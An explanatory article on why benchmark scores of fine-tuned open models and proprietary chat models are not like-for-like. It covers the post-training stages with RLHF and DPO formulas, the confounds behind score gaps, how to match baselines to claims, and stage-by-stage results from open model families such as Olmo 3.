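# Comparing fine-tuned open models with proprietary chat models: why the scores are not like-for-like, and how to make and label fair comparisons

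## How chat models are trained, and what a reference row is

Researchers who train a language model usually want to compare it with the commercial models people already use. Their own model is often an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), run it and train it further. The commercial model is a proprietary chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Outsiders can use it only through its maker's service, and the maker doesn't release the weights or most details of the training. Both models answer the same test questions, and their scores go into one table. But the models differ in many ways besides the one the researchers worked on, so the gap between the scores has no single cause.

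Here is an invented example, for a test of 500 questions.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Open base model | 58 − 17 = 41% |
| Same model after supervised fine-tuning on the researchers' data | 58% |
| Proprietary chat model (for reference) | 76% |

The rise from 41% to 58% comes from the training, because the researchers tested the same model in the same way before and after training it on their data. The original model is a controlled baseline, meaning that it differs from the trained model only in the factor under study. Some of the 17-point gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from getting better at the task.

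The 18-point gap between 58% and 76% has several possible causes. The proprietary model started from other weights, went through kinds of training that the open model never had, and ran inside a commercial service. Each of these differences is a confound, meaning a difference other than the one under study that could explain the gap. The words "for reference" mark the line as a reference row, which gives readers a rough sense of how hard the test is and how well a good product does on it. The people who print such a row often did not run the test on that product themselves. For example, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic took most figures for other developers' models from those developers' own publications or from public leaderboards.

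### From text predictor to chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text, then 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material heavy in mathematics and code, then 50 or 100 billion tokens with many long documents.

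Pretraining produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training (all training after pretraining), explains that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute built on the same base, produced two sentences about Bush and his dates in office. Both models named the right president, but a strict scoring program might well have failed the base model because of the extra text.

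Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes most of that change. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe ChatGPT later used. InstructGPT's SFT needed only about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by hired labelers. The researchers in the invented table also used SFT, but on one task. A company uses it on thousands of kinds of request, so "SFT" in two rows of a table can mean very different things.

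Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of on example answers. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and trained the model to produce the sort of answer that ranked high. SFT gives the model one text to copy token by token, whereas preference optimisation, as Lambert explains, works on whole responses and also includes responses to avoid. The comparisons need not come from people. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), *Olmo 3*'s preference data include 125,000 pairs in which the larger model Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared the two answers in these pairs, and the larger model's was assumed to be better.

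The newest stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result (for example, whether the number matches or the code passes its tests), and training makes successful attempts more likely. This stage can raise scores substantially without any preference data. Türkoğlu (2026) describes in *Large Language Models* how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and format. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during that training.

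Developers can save the model after any stage, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. With an open model family, researchers can therefore test the same model after different stages of training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four checkpoints for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, one after SFT, one after preference optimisation, and the final chat model. A proprietary service normally offers only the final model.

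You often can't tell from a name which checkpoint it refers to. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, SFT and "aligned" checkpoints from seven families. The "aligned" checkpoint was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO, explained below) in four families, reinforcement learning from human feedback in two, and a reinforcement-learning method named GRPO in the last, the mathematics model DeepSeekMath. One name can also cover two checkpoints. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives exam scores for the finished chat model and standard benchmark scores for the base model, both under the name GPT-4.

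### The formulas behind RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first needs a reward model, a network that gives any answer a number. Developers fit it to the comparisons so that the difference between two answers' rewards predicts which one people preferred:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

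Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r_\phi$ the reward model with weights $\phi$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

The language model then trains to earn a high reward without drifting far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state an objective that comes to

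$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\, d_\theta(x,y) \,\big]$$

- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, usually the SFT checkpoint.
- $\mathbb{E}[\cdot]$ is an average over a collection of prompts and over the answers that the model now gives to them.
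- $d_\theta(x,y)$ is the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$, which measures how far the model has drifted on one answer. Its average over the model's answers, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models give the same probabilities.
- $\beta$ sets the price of drift. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point.

The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those in the comparison data. Without the penalty, the model being trained could learn to produce odd texts that score highly without being good, or to repeat a few safe answers.

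DPO reaches the same objective with less machinery. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the RLHF problem. The best possible model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, that says the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the preference probability gives a loss that needs no reward model:

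$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, d_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, d_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbols have the same meanings as before, but the average is now over a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$.

In one invented pair, the prompt is "Is 91 a prime number?", the preferred answer is "No, 91 is 7 times 13." and the rejected answer is "Yes, 91 is prime." This example uses natural logarithms and $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used.

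| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability in the starting model | −9.0 | −7.0 |
| Log-probability partway through training | −8.0 | −11.0 |
| Change (the log ratio in the formula) | +1.0 | −4.0 |

The starting model gave the wrong answer about seven times the probability of the correct one. Before the first update, the model being trained is identical to the starting model, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. Partway through training, the bracket is $0.1 \times (1.0 - (-4.0)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$, the loss has dropped to 0.474, and the correct answer is now about twenty times as likely as the wrong one. The pair's weight in the update is $\sigma$ of the bracket with its sign reversed, so it has fallen from $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ to $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$.

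The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the log-probabilities had ended at −10.0 and −13.0, the loss would still be 0.474, even though the preferred answer would have become less likely than at the start.

Neither formula includes a benchmark score. Training on preferences raises a test score if the preferred answers resemble answers that score well on the test, and can lower it otherwise. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, trained models whose answers people preferred but whose scores fell on some public tests.

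### RLHF as one stage among several

In 2022, "trained with RLHF" described almost everything that separated a chat model from its base model. InstructGPT was trained with SFT and RLHF, and neither took much compute. Türkoğlu gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining the largest GPT-3 model, 4.9 for SFT and 60 for RLHF (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day).

RLHF "is now just one piece of post-training", Lambert writes, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks takes a growing share of the computing. The reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B ran for four weeks on 200 processors, or about 134,000 processor-hours. Pretraining took just under a million processor-hours, going by the timings that Ettinger and colleagues report.

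Developers who published their recipes in 2026 disagree on where preference data belongs and whether it needs its own stage. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), RLHF is one signal in a final round of reinforcement learning that also uses checkable tasks. That round follows SFT and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model supplies token-by-token targets on text the student model has produced. Post-training in *Thomson* (2026) begins with two rounds of DPO and has no separate SFT pass, because the developers had already mixed instruction-style data into an earlier stage. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists SFT, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the training of twelve specialist models, and distillation of all twelve into one. It names no preference stage, and neither does the similar outline in *InfiX-V1* (2026). In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a round of SFT follows reinforcement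 learning to fill gaps that testing had exposed. Companies that use RLHF seldom run it only once, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data and reward models that developers keep updating.

The training mixture of a proprietary model is mostly a guess. Anthropic mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" and paid workers who help through "preference selection", so preference data is used at some stage, but the card's account of training doesn't list stages or amounts. A row labelled "proprietary model (RLHF)" therefore names only one part of the training, and the model's points may well come from another part.

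### The parts of the gap

Suppose one could turn the fine-tuned open model into the proprietary one by a series of swaps, measuring the score after each. The 18 points would then split up like this:

$$S_{\text{chat}} - S_{\text{SFT}} = \Delta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{post}} + \Delta_{\text{pref}} + \Delta_{\text{prep}} + \Delta_{\text{serve}} + \Delta_{\text{score}} + \varepsilon$$

| Part | What it covers |
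|---|---|
| $\Delta_{\text{base}}$, base model | Size, architecture, and the amount and quality of pretraining text |
| $\Delta_{\text{post}}$, general post-training | Broad SFT, distillation, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
| $\Delta_{\text{pref}}$, preference optimisation | RLHF, DPO and their relatives |
| $\Delta_{\text{prep}}$, test-task preparation | Training on data that resemble the test, whether or not they include its questions |
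| $\Delta_{\text{serve}}$, serving system | Hidden instructions, safety filters, tools and settings around the weights |
| $\Delta_{\text{score}}$, scoring method | Points won or lost because an answer suits the prompt format or marking rule, and not because it is better or worse |
| $\varepsilon$, sampling noise | Luck in the choice of questions and in the model's random choice of words |

Any part can be negative. The researchers in the example trained their model on the task it was tested on, so $\Delta_{\text{prep}}$ may favour the open model, and the other parts may add up to well over 18 points. But the proprietary model may also have been trained on the task. OpenAI, for instance, included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's pretraining text, and disclosed this beside the model's score of 92%.

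The serving system can change scores even when the weights are identical. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two services that run the same weights, with extra safeguards on Fable 5. The two score about the same except where the safety filters trigger, in which case Fable 5 scores like an older model, Opus 4.8.

Prompts can shift a result just as easily. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. That fell to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues put a few worked examples in front of GPT-3's prompts, without changing its weights.

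Noise is the easiest part to estimate. With 500 questions and independent errors, the standard error of the 18-point difference is about 2.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 24 points. Luck in the choice of questions does not explain this gap, though it could explain a four-point gap.

The equation is exact, but only as bookkeeping, because the parts interact and the size of each depends on the order of the swaps. Pretend that the two models differ only in base model and preference optimisation, and that someone has managed to test all four combinations:

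| | Without preference optimisation | With preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Open base model | 58 | 60 |
| Proprietary base model | 68 | 76 |

If we change the base model first, it accounts for 10 of the 18 points and preference optimisation accounts for 8. If we change preference optimisation first, it accounts for 2 points and the base model accounts for 16. Both splits are valid because preference optimisation adds 2 points on one base model and 8 on the other, so its contribution to the gap has no single value.

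*OPD Before RL* (2026) gives an example of this from real training runs. It prepared models for reinforcement learning with either SFT or a form of on-policy distillation. The two sets of checkpoints had comparable scores, but the same kind of reinforcement learning then improved the distilled ones substantially more in all three models tried. These gains were measured on 500 health questions that overlapped with the training data, so they are evidence about how training proceeds, not about performance on new questions. Preparation for the test can also interact with later stages. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work on a base model whose training data had contained the test, where reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards raised scores as much as real rewards did.

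The grid is complete only because its numbers are invented. In practice, the researchers have only the 58 and the 76. Nobody outside the company can train or test the models that would give the two scores in between, and those scores can't be worked out by subtracting 58 from 76.

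## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

Researchers could use the 58% and 76% in the invented table to claim that their training data improved the model, that users should pick the proprietary model, that a system can get three quarters of these questions right, or that open models are 18 points behind. Each claim needs a different comparison, so it helps to settle on the claim before choosing the baselines.

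| Claim | What must be equal | Does a proprietary score help? |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: our data or method improved the model | Everything except the data or method: starting checkpoint, other training, prompts, settings, scoring | No. The evidence is the same model without the data or method |
| Choice: this model is the better one for a user today | The user's task and the standard of success. Each model runs the way the user would run it | Yes, if the proprietary model is one of the user's options |
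| Existence: some system can reach this level | Nothing, because the claim compares no models. The test does have to measure the task | Yes, and one score can be enough |
| Gap: open models trail proprietary ones by this much | The tests, the rule for picking models on each side, and the effort spent on prompting each one | Yes, it is half of the measurement |

### Cause and choice

Suppose a company wants to sort customer emails by topic. It tests two systems on 1,000 of its own emails, running each as it would in daily use. A fine-tuned open model sorts 91% of them correctly and a proprietary chat model sorts 86%. The 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two cost about the same to run, the company should use the open model, and it doesn't need to know why that model did better. The open model may have been trained on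 very similar emails when the proprietary one wasn't. That would be a serious confound in a study of training methods, but it doesn't change which model the company should use.

Now suppose the people who fine-tuned the open model want to say that their training data works. The 91% and the 86% are no help to them, because the same two scores fit all of these cases:

| Open model before fine-tuning | Open model after fine-tuning | Proprietary model | Effect of fine-tuning |
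|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 86% | +21 points |
| 91% | 91% | 86% | none |
| 94% | 91% | 86% | −3 points |

In the last case, the researchers' model beat a commercial product even though their own training had made it worse. To detect this, they need the open model's score before fine-tuning, which more careful testing of the proprietary model can't provide. If they want to credit a new training method rather than training in general, they also need to train the same starting model on the same data with the old method and compare the results.

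Wolfe (2024) compared three open models with two leading closed ones. Low-cost fine-tuning made the open models competitive with closed models that had only a few worked examples in the prompt. That result is useful to someone who has training data and a small budget. But the two sides differ in both the model and how it was prepared, so the comparison alone can't show how much the fine-tuning added.

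*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a review of more than 250 papers that needed access to model weights, includes another case. In one of those papers, researchers merged a general model with a biology model, also applied SFT, and reached about the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical benchmarks. The result suggests that open models can compete in that field, but it doesn't show how much of the performance came from the merging and how much from the SFT. Separating the two would require scores for the unmerged models and for the merged model without SFT.

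The choice claim holds only for the company's own emails, at current prices, and for the version of the service that it tested. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept that researchers could compare closed systems as complete commercial products if the versions stayed fixed, though without learning why one does better. They also warn scientists against choosing a closed model for a study based only on its reported performance. The same caution makes sense for the company, because a leaderboard score is weak evidence of how well a model will handle its emails, and its own trial is much better evidence.

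### Existence and gap

A proprietary score is good evidence for the existence claim. Michaelov and colleagues consider whether a closed model is enough for each aim a study might have. They answer yes for an existence proof, but "only in principle" for comparing models, because the service can change without notice, its score belongs to the whole service and not just the model inside, and outsiders usually see only its text output. Because a high score still shows that some system can do the task at that level, they accept it as an "upper baseline (however unstable)" for more open models, much as translation researchers have used Google Translate.

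The word "upper" in "upper baseline" can mislead, though, because an open model can score higher, as the one in the email example did. The 76% in the invented table shows only that the best achievable score is at least 76%, or at least about 72% after allowing for chance variation on a 500-question test. The label can reasonably mean only that the product will usually score higher than the open model.

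The score also doesn't show that the researchers' own model could match it with better training. Rogers (2023), in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, a post written shortly after the release of GPT-4, points out that such a result comes from "some unspecified combination of current methods and data". That combination might include a much larger model, or the test questions themselves. If the training text contained the questions with their answers, the 76% might be a much less interesting existence proof, showing only that a system can recall those answers.

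The gap claim is about two whole groups of models, so the result depends on which models represent each group. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the best models from each. Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models on its index, which combines many benchmarks, by four months on average, or 8 points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

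Other pairs from the same data give very different results. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, three days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

| Open-weight model | Proprietary model | Open model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.5 (158.2) | −6.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b (140.8) | GPT-5.5 (158.2) | −17.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.4 mini (148.7) | +2.9 |

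None of these scores is wrong, but gpt-oss-120b dates from August 2025 and GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller version of its maker's main model, so there is no reason to assume they represent open and proprietary models in general. The same problem arises when a paper compares one fine-tuned open model with one proprietary model, because the result shows only the difference between those two.

Comparing even a well-chosen pair of models leaves out a lot. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single number because that hides which capabilities the models cover. Open models could match closed ones on school mathematics but lag far behind on long software tasks, and the average gap could be the same as if they lagged equally on both. A claim about the gap is safer when it includes the task, the models and the date.

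### Whether reviewers can require a proprietary baseline

Authors sometimes include a proprietary score only because they expect a reviewer to ask for one. Rogers's 2023 post argues against that habit. Researchers in natural language processing had long expected every paper to beat some standard model, such as BERT, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 seemed likely to become the next such models. The post proposes that reviewers and conference chairs should not require comparison with a model unless it is open and "reasonably reproducible".

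Rogers calls a model "open" if people can download it, run it offline and pass it on, and if its makers document the training data of each version. A model is "reasonably reproducible" if its makers have published enough for others to build it again, given enough computing power. BLOOM, a large multilingual model, counts as reasonably reproducible even though rebuilding it would take a supercomputer.

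The argument for the rule is mostly about the claim that a new method caused a model to beat GPT-4. To support that claim, researchers would have to know that GPT-4 doesn't already use a similar method and that neither model had seen the test. They would also have to rule out model size, training data, training settings and a lucky random seed as explanations. They can't do this from outside OpenAI, so the argument is very hard to rebut for this claim.

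It also supports a looser definition of "open" than the one Rogers gives. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma come with weights but without training data. Neither would therefore count as open under Rogers's definition. Yet a Llama model before fine-tuning is a sound controlled baseline for the same model afterwards, because both checkpoints learned from the same pretraining text. Hidden data can still limit how far the result generalises, since a model that has already seen the test may respond to further training in unusual ways.

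ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for Association for Computational Linguistics conferences, tells reviewers in its list of common review faults that asking for a comparison with a closed model is "only reasonable if it directly bears on the claim the authors are making". Its reasons are test contamination and the general lack of information about closed models. Authors can report a review that ignores this advice. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on closed models.

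Under this test, a paper that claims only that its data raised a model's score from 41% to 58% can leave out the proprietary model. If it also calls its model "state of the art" or "a replacement for ChatGPT", it is making a choice claim, and a reviewer can fairly ask for the proprietary model's score. The same guidelines treat badly tuned baselines, including those with careless prompts, as a fault. So a paper that does include a proprietary score can't claim its own model is better after testing the proprietary one with only a first-draft prompt.

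There is a reasonable case for asking more often than that. Readers choose among the products that exist, and a paper that leaves out the strongest ones can make a weak result look good. If the table left out the 76% score, readers might take the rise to 58% to mean the problem is nearly solved, and those who need the task done would not learn that a better system is already on sale. Rogers advises authors in this position to drop the "state of the art" claim and show an improvement over the best open solution. That deals with the cause claim but doesn't help a reader choosing a product.

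Weak baselines do matter in one way to the claim that a method caused an improvement. Baltes and colleagues note that open models often lag behind proprietary ones, which makes it difficult to demonstrate clear improvements with open models alone. A method that adds 17 points to a weak model may add nothing to a strong one, perhaps because the strong one already learned the same thing elsewhere. Trying the method on a stronger open model can settle this, but a proprietary score can't, because it comes from a model that never received the method.

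Judging by Epoch AI's four-month lag, strong open models seem to be available, but a laboratory may not be able to train them. Most of the open models in the papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for one graphics processor or a small cluster. The model a laboratory can afford to fine-tune may trail the proprietary model by much more than the best open model does. A reference row is an easy way to show readers that gap, as long as researchers don't use it as evidence for their method.

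Baltes and colleagues recommend that studies built on commercial models add an open model as a baseline, so that others can repeat at least part of the work. They cite a check of 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of those had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Incomplete materials explain most of these failures, so the check doesn't show how much the use of closed models contributed.

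Being able to rerun a test also matters more for a claim that some data or method causes an improvement than for a choice claim. A choice claim goes out of date as products and prices change, even if the test can be repeated. A causal claim is meant to hold after the tested models are obsolete, and other researchers can check it only if they can still access those models.

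## Measuring what preference optimisation does to scores

Measuring how preference optimisation changes a score requires testing the same model just before and just after that stage. Outsiders can't do this with a proprietary model, but a few developers have published such tests, and some open model families include the checkpoints anyone would need to run their own. In the open Olmo 3 family, the stage raised chat scores by roughly 7 to 28 points, did little to raise knowledge scores, and sometimes lowered scores for following exact instructions.

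### The GPT-4 exam comparison

In 2023, OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to the GPT-4 base model and to the model after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. GPT-4 is long out of date, but commercial labs rarely publish comparisons like this.

The average hides much larger movements. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15.

| Exam | Questions | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
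|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | about −34 |

Most of these changes amount to only a few questions, which is too little to conclude that RLHF helps with chemistry and harms algebra. If the two models' errors were independent, luck alone would produce 28 changes of about this size. But both models answered the same questions, so their errors probably overlap. That makes luck a weaker explanation, and a few of the changes may be real. The average change is more reliable than the change on any single exam. Its 95% interval, assuming independent errors, is about −3 to +3 points.

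The prompts helped the base model by putting worked examples from a similar exam, with explanations, before each question. The examples showed the response format, and the model could continue the pattern. The result therefore shows that RLHF changed little when the prompt already supplied the format. The test didn't measure how the base model would do for a user who simply types a question.

OpenAI left free-response questions out of its comparison of the base and RLHF models because it judged that its method for those questions probably favoured the RLHF model. The prompts were plain requests to write an essay or solve a problem. The RLHF model had learned to carry out requests and the base model hadn't, so a low score for the base model might have reflected a failure to do as asked rather than a lack of knowledge.

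The comparison also starts from the base model, not an SFT checkpoint, so the 0.3-point difference reflects all of post-training, including any SFT that OpenAI did. Measuring the effect of preference optimisation alone would require a checkpoint saved between SFT and preference optimisation.

### Stage-by-stage results from open models

*Tülu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe that runs SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Olmo 3 follows the same order, as does the 16-billion-parameter Instella-MoE family (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026), whose release includes a checkpoint from every major stage.

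Ettinger and colleagues published scores for each training stage of Olmo 3, which comes in two lines. Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training.

| Test | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct | 7B Think | 32B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 |
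| Mathematics (MATH) | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 |
| Harder mathematics (AIME 2025) | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 |
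| Safety | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 |

DPO had little effect on knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, changed by between −0.1 and +2.9 points. Scores on PopQA, a set of factual questions about less famous people and things, rose by 4 or 5 points in all four models, but the reinforcement learning that followed reversed part of that gain in two models and lowered the other two below their pre-DPO scores.

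The effect of DPO on mathematics scores depended on what the model had already learned. Both Instruct models gained 12 to 15 points, while the Think models, which had already trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces during SFT, moved by between −2 and +5. The Instruct models gave short answers after SFT. Preference training tends to make answers longer, which Ettinger and colleagues found useful on reasoning tasks. When they filtered the preference pairs to keep answers short, mathematics scores fell. Some of the Instruct models' gain may therefore come from writing out more of the working.

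On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow explicit instructions such as a word limit, DPO changed scores by between −3.3 and +0.3 points. Reinforcement learning then added between 1.5 and 12.3 points. Some of the constraints in the reinforcement learning prompts came from IFEval, so this gain partly reflects preparation for the test.

Chat quality, measured by AlpacaEval, improved most, by 6.7 to 27.5 points. AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers. The Instruct models' preference data included pairs judged by GPT-4.1, so the models were trained towards much the same preferences that the test measures. Safety scores hardly changed, apart from a 3-point fall in the 32B Instruct model.

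These results help interpret the 18-point gap in the invented table. If the 500 questions were multiple-choice tests of knowledge, preference optimisation probably would not explain most of the gap. If they were open-ended chat prompts scored by an LLM judge, a preference-optimisation stage like Olmo's could explain all 18 points. But a company's preference data may have a different effect, so subtracting the Olmo figures from a proprietary model's score would not reliably correct it.

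It's also risky to credit preference optimisation with the difference between the SFT checkpoint and the finished model. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is the 32B Think model after a longer run of reinforcement learning. Its IFEval score rose from 83.9 after SFT to 93.8 at the end, even though it fell at the DPO stage. Its AlpacaEval score was 69.1 at both points, so comparing only those two would miss that DPO raised it to 78.6 and reinforcement learning brought it back down.

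Ettinger and colleagues measured how much scores vary when they repeat a test on the same model. The typical standard deviation was about 1.2 points for AlpacaEval and 0.9 for IFEval, but only 0.2 or 0.3 for MMLU and MATH. The big gains in chat and mathematics are far larger than this variation. The falls on IFEval are less certain, and elsewhere in the same paper the 32B Think model's fall is 1.4 points instead of 3.3. The developers also used these tests to choose the learning rate and the amount of preference data, so the gains are probably somewhat larger than they would be on fresh tests.

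Another open family shows the same emphasis on chat and behaviour. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that preference training raised the 8B model's average from 49.3% to 54.8% and the 70B model's from 55.3% to 61.2%. Chat rose by 8.7 points in the smaller model and 25.9 in the larger one. Tool use rose by about 13 points in both, and agreement with the developers' charter for model behaviour rose by more than 20 points. These averages come from the tests the developers used while building the models, and a set with more knowledge questions might well have shown a smaller gain.

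### Separating the method from the data

Preference training also exposes a model to new answers, so a gain might come from the answers themselves rather than from the comparison between them. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on a development version of the 7B Think model.

| Training | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 |
| Further SFT on the preferred answers only | 64.5 |
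| DPO with the same preferred answers and much worse rejected ones | 72.9 |

Further SFT on the preferred answers, which were written by Qwen3-32B, lowered the score on all ten tests. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these answers were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from. The same answers helped when preference training contrasted them with answers from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The gain in this case therefore came from the preference method and not just from extra text by a strong model.

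The difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers also mattered. When the developers tried to improve an older preference dataset with answers from newer, stronger models, they got no gain over the old data. They suspect that the rejected answers had become too good, and deliberately picking worse ones produced a gain.

They also tested the 7B Think model with neither DPO nor reinforcement learning, with each alone, and with both. This gives a grid like the earlier invented one, but with real scores.

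| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

On average, DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it, so the two stages hardly interacted overall. But on AIME 2025, DPO added 5.1 points without reinforcement learning and only 1.8 with it, while on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it added 2.8 without and 7.5 with. These differences on individual tests are less reliable than the averages, because each figure comes from a single run and GPQA was the noisiest test in the set.

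All of this evidence is about DPO. RLHF based on people's choices could have larger or smaller effects on any of these tests.

### Calibration and variety of answers

A model can get worse in other ways, such as calibration, while its accuracy score stays the same. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 answers an 80% chance of being right, about 80 of them are right. On part of MMLU, OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. Multiple-choice accuracy does not measure this change because it counts only the model's top choice, but any score that uses the model's stated probabilities would.

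The GPT-4 check can't show whether RLHF or an earlier stage caused the damage, but a study of a different kind of judgment suggests that SFT could be responsible. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Post-training lowered the models' sensitivity (their ability to tell the two kinds of text apart) by 0.34 on a scale where zero is chance. For an unbiased judge who starts at chance, with equal numbers of both kinds of text, that would be a fall from 50% correct to about 43%. Two of the models had checkpoints from each stage, and in both the change happened during SFT.

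The base and post-trained models also responded differently to being told what share of the texts was AI-written. A judge who learns that the share is four in five rather than half should multiply the odds of "AI" by four. Laubrock found that base models adjusted too little, while most post-trained models adjusted too much.

Post-training can also improve judgment. Several base models did badly when asked whether a statement containing a negation was true, and post-training corrected their answers. In both tasks, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states could recover the right answer much better than the models' poor answers suggested. Much of the change was in how the models turned their internal representations into answers.

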